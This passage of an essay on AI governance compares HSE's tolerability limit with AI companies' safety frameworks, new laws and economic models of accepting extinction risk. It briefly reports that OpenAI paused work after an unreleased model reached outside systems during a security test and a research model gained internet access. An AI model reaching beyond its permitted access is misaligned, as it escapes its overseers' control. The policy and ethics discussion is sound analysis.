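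If section 3 did apply, it would still require only what was reasonably practicable. A court might decide that a developer should have tested a model for longer or isolated it better. It is much less clear that it would tell a company to give up its main line of research, although *Edwards* allows the law to require a very large sacrifice when the risk is large enough.

A prohibition notice is closer to what campaigners want. Under section 22, an inspector who thinks that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can order it to stop, immediately if necessary. The inspector does not have to weigh the activity's benefits or show that the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year. The employer can appeal to an employment tribunal, and the inspector would then have to defend a disputed forecast about AI, which is harder than explaining the danger of an unguarded machine. This use of the power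 is untested too, and a regulator would probably hesitate to stop an entire industry on one inspector's opinion.

Ministers could also make regulations under section 15 that ban a process or allow it only under licence. But the Act was written to protect people from the dangers of work, and a developer might argue in court that preventing human extinction goes beyond this purpose. A statute written for AI, such as the one Alex Sobel has proposed, would avoid that argument. It would also leave the decision to Parliament, where HSE said in 1988 that final judgements about tolerability belong.

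### The promise made in Seoul

AI companies adopted HSE's vocabulary at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework would explain when such risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". In the most extreme circumstances, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that threshold. The document also records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

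This promise is very close to HSE's rule for the intolerable region. A company must either reduce the risk or stop, with no exception for an especially useful model or even for the exceptional reasons that HSE allows. The promise covers both development and release, which matters because a dangerous model could escape during training.

The main difference is who sets the limit. HSE published its limits and applies them to other people's activities, while the companies in Seoul promised to set their own, with input from governments and others "as appropriate". They could define a threshold by a model's abilities, by an estimate of risk or by the strength of their safeguards. A company could keep its promise by choosing a threshold it never expected to reach, and nobody could hold it to a stricter one, because the commitments are voluntary.

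At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's abilities could pose severe risks without safeguards, according to the UK government. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) interprets this agreement as a sign that governments were willing to challenge the limits companies set for themselves.

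### Should crossing the line always mean stopping?

Researchers disagree about how strictly a developer should treat a limit on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), by three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that such limits should inform decisions without determining them. The main reason it gives is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably. A strict rule would also tempt companies to produce low estimates, which a regulator would find hard to check.

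They suggest that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable and then work out which abilities would make a model exceed it. The company would then test its models mainly for those abilities. It is easier to find out whether a model can explain how to make a biological weapon than to estimate the chance that somebody will use the explanation in an attack.

Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep an ability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lenient, either because the ability would bring substantial benefits or because the company has good reason to doubt the estimates. HSE would not accept the benefits as a reason in the intolerable region. Koessler and colleagues therefore set no level of risk at which development must stop whatever the benefits, though they would rely more on risk limits as estimates improved. Meanwhile, they suggest that a company that exceeds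 a limit could be required to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the project.

They also argue that HSE's instruction to regulators to ignore benefits above the limit applies to using the limit, not to choosing it. Someone who sets a limit should always consider the benefits, and could allow more risk for a more valuable activity. This fits how HSE arrived at its own figures, which it based on risks that people already lived with in useful industries. But AI companies could use the same argument to seek a more lenient limit from the start, instead of asking for an exception to a limit of 1 in 10,000.

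Governments have chosen very different limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the frequencies at which accidents that kill 1,000 people become unacceptable. Britain's limit for transporting dangerous substances was 1 in 10,000 a year, while a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations was 1 in a billion, 100,000 times stricter. They conclude that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose a limit for AI, because a company that chooses its own is deciding how much danger other people should face.

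*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a firmer rule. A developer would start with a risk tolerance, the total risk it may not exceed. It would then decide how good its safeguards must be once a model reaches a certain level of ability. In the paper's invented example, a model that scores 60% on a test of hacking skill needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the developer cannot provide the required safeguards, "development must be put on hold" until it can.

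Under this proposal, a developer could allocate a larger share of its permitted risk to more beneficial abilities, but the benefits could not increase the total. HSE's intolerable region works the same way. Campos and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the tolerance through democratic processes. Until regulators do, they think companies should publish their own, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms in other industries.

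Once a model is capable of causing great harm, Campos and his colleagues want positive evidence that it won't. They noted in early 2025 that nobody had demonstrated a method that could provide strong guarantees of this for large language models, and Anthropic still describes aligning extremely powerful models as an unsolved problem. A company that followed the rule, with a tolerance anywhere near HSE's limit, would have to stop before it reached superintelligence and wait for such a method.

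Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, use "intolerable" more broadly. Their definition covers severe harm to public safety and human rights, as well as inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes to a society's values. They advise developers to leave a margin of safety for uncertain estimates, and want "good, not perfect" thresholds set soon rather than precise ones set after a disaster. They recommend thresholds for some harms but do not explicitly draw red lines for intolerable outcomes.

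Their broad definition suits a general policy on AI better than it suits an absolute prohibition. Governments usually weigh economic disruption against the benefits of new technology, and few people would want to rule out every invention that might cause mass unemployment. If the same word covers unemployment and extinction, a company has an excuse to weigh both against the benefits. HSE's framework also includes wider societal concerns, but HSE considers banning an activity because of them only if the public's objections can't be allayed.

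### What the companies wrote

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to score the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. The median overall score was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The table gives the scores of five well-known developers, including how well each framework defined the risk the company would tolerate and how firmly it committed the company to halt.

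| Company | Overall | Risk tolerance | Halting | What the framework said about halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Below 10% | 50% | Pause training of more capable models, with weaker wording about release |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 50% | Halt further development at "critical" levels of ability |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 50% | Stop if safeguards fail, but only for a model that "uniquely" enables a threat |
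| Google DeepMind | 20% | Below 10% | 25% or less | No clear, binding commitment |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 50% | "May temporarily fully shut down" a system if its risks are "material and unjustifiable" |

These scores need some caution. Stelling and most of her colleagues worked at SaferAI, and the standard they used was SaferAI's own proposal, by Campos and colleagues. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The scores measure what the companies wrote, which may not match how careful they are.

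The more specific findings depend little on the scoring. None of the companies stated a tolerance that combined a probability with a severity, as HSE's limits do. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not say what chance of this it would accept. The companies were least specific about misalignment and loss of control, the kind of failure most likely to cause extinction. For misuse, xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, but it set none for loss of control. Google DeepMind said that its thresholds for misalignment were exploratory, and did not attach criteria for acceptable risk to them.

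Some of the wording also allows considerations that HSE excludes. A risk is "unjustifiable" only if nothing justifies it, so xAI could defend a dangerous system by pointing to its benefits. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both left room to judge their safeguards against those of competitors. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its requirements if another developer had similarly dangerous models without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If every developer reasoned like this, the least careful one would set the standard for all.

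### New laws and OpenAI's pauses

Governments have begun to give these company documents legal force. A Californian law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This is almost the reverse of the British approach, in which the regulator chooses the boundary but the boundary is not law. A company in California can be fined for breaking its own rule, but this constrains it little if the rule is vague.

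The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to HSE's structure. An early draft, which Raman and colleagues quote, called for companies to describe when insufficient safeguards would keep them from proceeding with development. The final code of July 2025 sets no common level of acceptable risk. Each company sets its own criteria, including for the risk of losing control of a model, and goes ahead only if it judges that the risk meets them.

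Each company makes the first judgement, but the European Commission can review it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines, as The Next Web reported that month. Keeping a model out of Europe would not necessarily stop a company from training it elsewhere.

OpenAI now has two frameworks. In May 2026, it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code, and said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The two may define catastrophic risk differently, according to the newer framework, so their upper boundaries may differ too.

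Anthropic also still judges its own models against its thresholds. In November 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk, which covers help with novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in "Fable and Mythos 5.2", published that month, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

OpenAI twice paused some of its most advanced work in 2026. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a security test. It also began rewriting its safety rules, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research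 model had gained limited internet access.

These pauses are evidence that a leading developer can stop when it has a strong enough reason, even in a competitive market. As under HSE's rule, the work was supposed to resume only after OpenAI had improved its safeguards. But both pauses followed security incidents, not a finding that the risk of extinction was too high, and OpenAI itself decided when to stop and restart. A nuclear operator can also shut down a reactor voluntarily, but if it restarts too soon, ONR can intervene.

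In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), OpenAI said that it no longer gives models live internet access during frontier training, and that a central system can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also now requires an evidence-based argument for safety, and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and again before release. These measures make stopping easier and require better evidence for continuing, but they do not in themselves set a level of extinction risk at which OpenAI must stop regardless of the benefits.

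OpenAI has accepted that individual companies should not make this decision entirely on their own. In its policy aims, it says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", even if this slows progress. Such an agreement could set the same limit for every developer, so that none could use a competitor's weaker limit as an excuse.

In the latest American commitments, reported by Reuters on 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the measures Reuters described do not include a maximum level of risk.

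Outside auditors could still make a considerable difference if they are free to report what they find. In December 2025, all twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on whether they had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Auditors could reveal whether a company had ignored its own rules. But if those rules set no limit on extinction risk, an auditor cannot tell the company that it has exceeded one.

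## Is it right to disregard benefits above a line?

If a government set a maximum level of extinction risk, it would have to explain why no benefit from AI could justify exceeding it. AI might cure most diseases and make everyone much richer, so refusing to count the benefits could mean giving up a great deal. People who defend refusing usually say that nobody may put others in grave danger without their consent. Economists who have modelled the choice prefer to weigh the benefits against the risk, however high the risk is, though they disagree enormously about how much risk the benefits justify.

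### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagines riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to refuse. He compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release the model GPT-5.

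Häggström thinks Altman had even more reason to hold back than the driver. Nobody knows the odds for AI, eight billion people are at risk instead of four people, and the driver at least asks the passengers. Häggström concedes that the benefits are also larger, since a useful AI model does far more good than saving five minutes. But asking matters however large the benefit is. A passenger in labour might gladly accept the jump if the hospital were across the canal, but the driver would still have to ask her.

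Getting consent from eight billion people is hard. Häggström accepts that if everyone had a veto, no project that affected many people could go ahead, and the technological progress that made the world rich would stop. Under majority rule, some people would face the danger without agreeing to it, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

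Majority consent is hard to reconcile with the equity criterion behind HSE's top region, which gives each person a right to protection. Three passengers can't agree to the jump on behalf of a fourth who refuses. A limit on risk deals with the veto problem better. People impose small risks on one another without asking permission when they drive or heat their homes. If the right to protection covers only risks above some level, these activities can continue, and anyone who wants to impose a greater risk has to get consent or stop. This is a good reason to have a line, though it doesn't show that the line should be at 1 in 10,000 a year.

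The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that everyone name the highest extinction risk they would accept from AI, which he calls their "Faust parameter". His own is 2%, partly because he hopes AI would save humanity from other dangers. At HSE's limit for the public, a person would take about 200 years to accumulate that much risk. Häggström won't name a figure, but says his is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against allowing 2% for each new model, because after 35 releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. Giving everyone a veto would let the most cautious person set the limit for everybody, but if nobody had one, people like Aaronson could impose 2% on people who would accept far less.

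### When everyone shares the danger and the gains

HSE's example of a dam involves two groups, people who live below it and people further away who only benefit. The risk of extinction from AI does not divide people this way, because AI developers would die along with everyone else, and almost anyone might benefit if AI cured cancer. A critic of the limit can therefore argue that nobody is sacrificing one group for another, and that humanity is more like a single person weighing a risk against the chance of a better life, as people do all the time.

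But people who share a danger equally can have different reasons to accept it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. Suppose that AI would either kill everyone or add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with 5 years left would raise their life expectancy by accepting any extinction risk below 80%, while someone with 60 years left would do so only if the risk was below 25%. At 50%, the older person has good reason to go ahead and the younger one has good reason to refuse, but the same decision applies to both.

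Sharing a danger also does not give anyone permission to impose it on others. The taxi driver would die in the crash too, which suggests he sincerely thinks the jump is worth trying, but the passengers still have not agreed to it.

The fairness argument is nevertheless weaker for AI than for the dam. If AI's benefits reached everyone about equally, nobody could complain of bearing the risk for other people's gain, and the case for a hard limit would depend almost entirely on consent.

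### People not yet born

Future generations can't consent either, but it is unclear whether extinction would wrong them. A right has to belong to somebody, and if humanity died out in 2040, nobody would be born in 2100 to hold one. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so extinction harms only the people it kills. On the total view, which counts all the wellbeing there will ever be, extinction also destroys the value of every life that would have followed. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, compared these views in a May lecture, *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He called the unborn "unrepresented stakeholders" because they cannot vote, bargain or sue.

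A right to protection covers anyone born before the catastrophe, including children born in the next few years. It also covers later generations better against permanent disempowerment than against extinction, because after a permanent loss of control they would exist and would live with the result of a risk their ancestors took without their consent.

Anyone who wants to protect the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct has to rely on the total view, which means weighing risks against benefits again, with enormous numbers of lives. By one of Bostrom's earlier estimates, 10^16 people could still live on Earth. Häggström calculates that a one in a million chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which include people living beyond Earth, would make it hard to justify even crossing a street, since any action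 has some tiny chance of starting a global catastrophe. Häggström cares about future generations but now considers this argument an impractical detour, because AI threatens people who are already alive.

### The case for weighing at every level

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also object to basing policy on future lives. They argue that doing so would lead governments to impose extreme costs on living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They would instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis that counts only people now alive. They use published estimates to put the average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade at about 1%, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They conclude that governments should spend far more on preventing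 catastrophes even if future generations do not matter.

Weighing AI's risks against its benefits can therefore justify heavy spending on safety. Leigh cites work by the Stanford economist Charles Jones in which people who care only about themselves would spend more than 8% of national income each year on reducing AI's existential risk. Leigh accepts that nobody can calculate that risk the way an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire, but he still wants to keep cost-benefit analysis, because without it governments would have no disciplined way to account for how much humanity stands to lose. He compares transformative AI to a bridge that halves the journey time but has a tiny chance of collapsing under everyone on it. An economist would decide whether to open the bridge by asking how tiny the chance is and how much the shorter journey is worth.

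### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, built a simple model of this choice. While people run an advanced AI, consumption per person grows at a rate g of 10% a year, five times the usual American rate. Each year also brings a probability δ that everyone dies. After T years,

consumption = c₀ × e^(gT)

chance of survival = e^(−δT)

where c₀ is consumption today. To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount for ever. The only decision is how long to run the AI.

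Another year of running it raises everyone's consumption by g and takes away everyone's future with probability δ. If v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, the extra year is worth it as long as

δ × v ≤ g

The amounts Americans pay to avoid small risks imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. If δ is 1%, the loss from another year is equivalent to 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so people should start. If δ is 2%, the loss is equivalent to 12%, so they should never start.

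As people grow richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. When v reaches 10, a 1% risk cancels out 10% growth, and they should stop. How soon this happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists measure with γ. The table gives Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1%.

| γ | What an extra dollar is worth once consumption has doubled | How long to run the AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
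|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half as much | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | A quarter as much | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | An eighth as much | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With γ at 1, people would accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ at 2, the value of life has an upper limit, however rich people become. If life today has a value of 6 on Jones's scale, unlimited wealth could raise it only to 7, so people would have little reason to risk their lives for more wealth.

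Jones says his risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up", but they are useful for comparison because Hubinger's estimate comes to at least 1.05% a year. In the model, AI is no longer worth starting once the risk reaches about 1.67% a year, so people who share Hubinger's view could put the risk above or below that level.

### If AI also lengthens lives

In a second version of the model, people face the whole risk once, when they switch the AI on, and their alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year. With γ at 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth. If AI made consumption infinite overnight, that limit would rise only to 7.1%. With γ at 3, the limits are 1.9% and 2.6%.

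Longer lives make a much bigger difference. If AI brought 10% growth and also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk would be 29% with γ at 2 and 26.5% with γ at 3. Jones explains that extra years of life are "in the same units" as the danger. In the model, each extra decade of life is worth as much as the one before, while extra consumption is worth less the more people already have.

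Jones leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people would disagree, and that counting extinction as worse could lower the risk his model accepts.

### Would a representative person refuse?

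Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a much more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a planner who acts for a representative person, whose preferences stand in for everybody's. With γ at 2 and AI that raises growth to 30% a year, this person would accept a one-off extinction risk of only about 1 in 100,000. If the risk kept growing as people became richer, this person would refuse AI altogether. With γ at 1, the same person would accept a one-off risk of 45%.

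Jones also sets γ at 2, but the people in his model accept a risk thousands of times larger. The difference comes mainly from an assumption about how good life already is. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption, C, in multiples of the minimum a person needs to survive. With γ at 2, they value a year of life at 1 − 1/C, which can never exceed 1. Their results imply that C is now about 47,000, so a year of life already has 99.998% of its maximum possible value and AI can add almost nothing to it.

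This also makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, while Jones gets 6 years from what people pay for safety. If C were 7, which matches Jones's figure, Growiec and Prettner's formula would allow a risk of about 8%. Their limit of 1 in 100,000 is therefore weak support for a ban.

The results on spending hold up better. Even with γ at 1, when people are most willing to gamble, they would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

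### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom did much to make extinction a subject of serious research, but in 2026 he argued that superintelligence could be worth a very large risk of it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves radically. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it with an extinction risk of x raises life expectancy if

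(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom accepts that developers may delay superintelligence to wait for better safety research, as a patient may wait for a better surgeon. About 170,000 people die each day, so if AI would have saved them all, a year's delay means about 62 million more deaths, or 0.76% of humanity. On that count, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk by more than 0.76 percentage points. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, developers should move quickly until they have the technology, then pause for months or a few years to test it before releasing it.

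Häggström was appalled, mainly because Bostrom never mentions consent. The comparison with surgery makes the omission more obvious. Surgeons need a patient's permission even when the operation is clearly in the patient's interest, and no hospital would operate on an entire ward without consent just because the average patient would live longer.

Häggström also doubts that people want the bargain. He thinks most would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom allows for some caution, since he recognises that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. But his adjustment is mild, and in his simplest case it would lower the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. Bostrom could reply that people have not thought carefully about how much life they stand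 to gain. Häggström considers it paternalism to risk everyone's life against their wishes on that basis.

Bostrom considers only people who are alive now, and says that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. It does show that a hard limit could lead to a great many deaths. If AI really could end ageing, a regulator who disregarded its benefits would be disregarding the deaths it could prevent as well as the money.

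### When weighing and a limit agree

The table gives the largest one-off extinction risk that each calculation would accept.

| Calculation | What happens if AI goes well | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 2 | 30% growth | 0.001% |
| Jones, γ = 3 | 10% growth | 1.9% |
| Jones, γ = 2 | 10% growth | 4.9% |
| Jones, γ = 2 | 10% growth and lives twice as long | 29% |
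| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1 | 30% growth | 45% |
| Bostrom, simplest case | Lives of 1,400 years | 97% |

HSE's limit is yearly, so it is easiest to compare with Jones's first model, in which the danger also recurs every year. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, both methods allow AI, and the optimal time to run it in the model is about 50 years if γ is 2. Above 1.67% a year, both forbid it. Between those levels, HSE's limit rules AI out, but the model allows people to start running it. Most of the published estimates that exceed HSE's limit are in this range, including the median AI researcher's, so Jones's model usually doesn't support a prohibition where HSE's limit would require one.

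The range of risks over which the two methods disagree shrinks as AI's benefits do. If AI raised growth by only 0.06% a year, weighing benefits against risks would rule it out at 1 in 10,000, exactly where the limit does. For any smaller benefit, weighing would be stricter than the limit. If AI doubled lifespans, the range would be wider. The methods can also agree when waiting would sacrifice little, because an economist who included that option would postpone AI too.

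### Permitted one at a time

Philosophers have a different objection to hard limits. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, 2006) describes a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Suppose it is always wrong to kill an innocent person but permissible to kill someone who is attempting murder, and nobody knows whether the skier is innocent. A rule against killing anyone who might be innocent would forbid almost all self-defence. The natural solution is a threshold, such as allowing the shot if the skier is less than 5% likely to be innocent.

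Suppose two skiers are on different slopes, each threatening ten people and each with a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits shooting either one. But the chance of killing at least one innocent person by shooting both is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, which is above the threshold, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both. Jackson and Smith think this counts against absolute moral rules in general.

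In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney cites 2008 replies defending thresholds by Hawley and by Aboodi and colleagues. Aboodi and his colleagues argue that such rules protect each person separately. Each skier has a 4% chance of being an innocent victim, and shooting the other skier does not change that. Neither skier has a complaint that meets the threshold, so both shots are permissible.

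This reply works for the skiers because the two shots endanger different people. Two AI projects endanger the same people, so each person can complain about the combined risk. Whether one company may proceed then depends on what the others are doing. This is no stranger than being allowed into an eight-person lift only if fewer than eight people are already in it.

Tarsney tries to derive a threshold instead of choosing one. In his example, someone has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. He assumes that nothing is better than keeping a promise and nothing is worse than breaking one. If there is a 50% chance that the promise was real, painting has a 50% chance of the best outcome and no chance of the worst, while going to the game has a 50% chance of the worst and no chance of the best. Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level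 of goodness, so the person ought to paint. Below 50%, painting is no longer at least as likely to reach every level.

This is a neat explanation of why there should be a threshold at all, but it helps little with extinction, because a rule that forbade AI only when the chance of catastrophe was at least 50% would be far weaker than HSE's. Tarsney also admits that his solution to the problem of combined acts is intuitively imperfect.

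Jackson and Smith's objection is also less damaging to HSE's limit than to an absolute moral rule. In their example, nobody knows whether shooting the skier would break the rule, because that depends on whether the skier is innocent. HSE's limit applies to the risk itself, so someone who imposes a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year has exceeded it even if nobody dies.

### Is the line arbitrary?

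A sharp threshold can still look arbitrary. Tarsney asks why going to the game should be acceptable when the chance of breaking a promise is 27% but forbidden when it is 28%. A developer could ask the same about risks just below and just above HSE's limit.

Many useful rules draw a precise line even though a slightly different one would have been just as reasonable. People don't suddenly become wiser when they turn eighteen, but a country that tested each person's maturity before letting them vote would give whoever ran the test a great deal of power. This argument supports having an exact number more than it supports the particular number HSE chose.

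Weighing benefits against risks can also give very different answers when the risk estimate changes slightly. In Jones's model with γ at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1%, but should never switch it on if the risk is 2%. No one could reliably tell those two risks apart. The result also depends on γ, how much AI would lengthen lives and how much the future matters, and reasonable people disagree about all three. An economist can at least show how the answer changes with each assumption, whereas a regulator who applies a fixed limit has already made such choices for everyone.

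The better argument for a fixed limit is that interested parties find it harder to argue away. A developer who has to pass a cost-benefit test can promise larger benefits, perhaps sincerely. In Jones's model with γ at 2, promising to double lifespans raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%, and nobody can check the promise until the AI is running. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the leaders of AI companies are probably less averse to risk than most people, given how they succeeded in business, and that competition may also push them to gamble. Under a fixed limit, what they may do doesn't depend on their optimism about the benefits or their appetite for risk.

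An economist could accept this argument and still weigh benefits against risks. A government could weigh them once, when it set the limit, and then refuse to reopen the question for each new model. It would lose the benefits of any project that was worth the risk but exceeded the limit, but it might lose less than it would by trusting every developer's forecast. It would also have to set the limit before companies had too much money at stake, since they would lobby for a generous one.

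A developer subject to a fixed limit can still dispute the size of the risk. If a regulator had to prove that the risk exceeded 1 in 10,000 a year, a developer could probably find an expert who estimated it to be lower, and the limit would achieve little. Häggström, like Price, would put the burden of proof on developers. The uncertainty would then count against the developer, who is best placed to reduce it.
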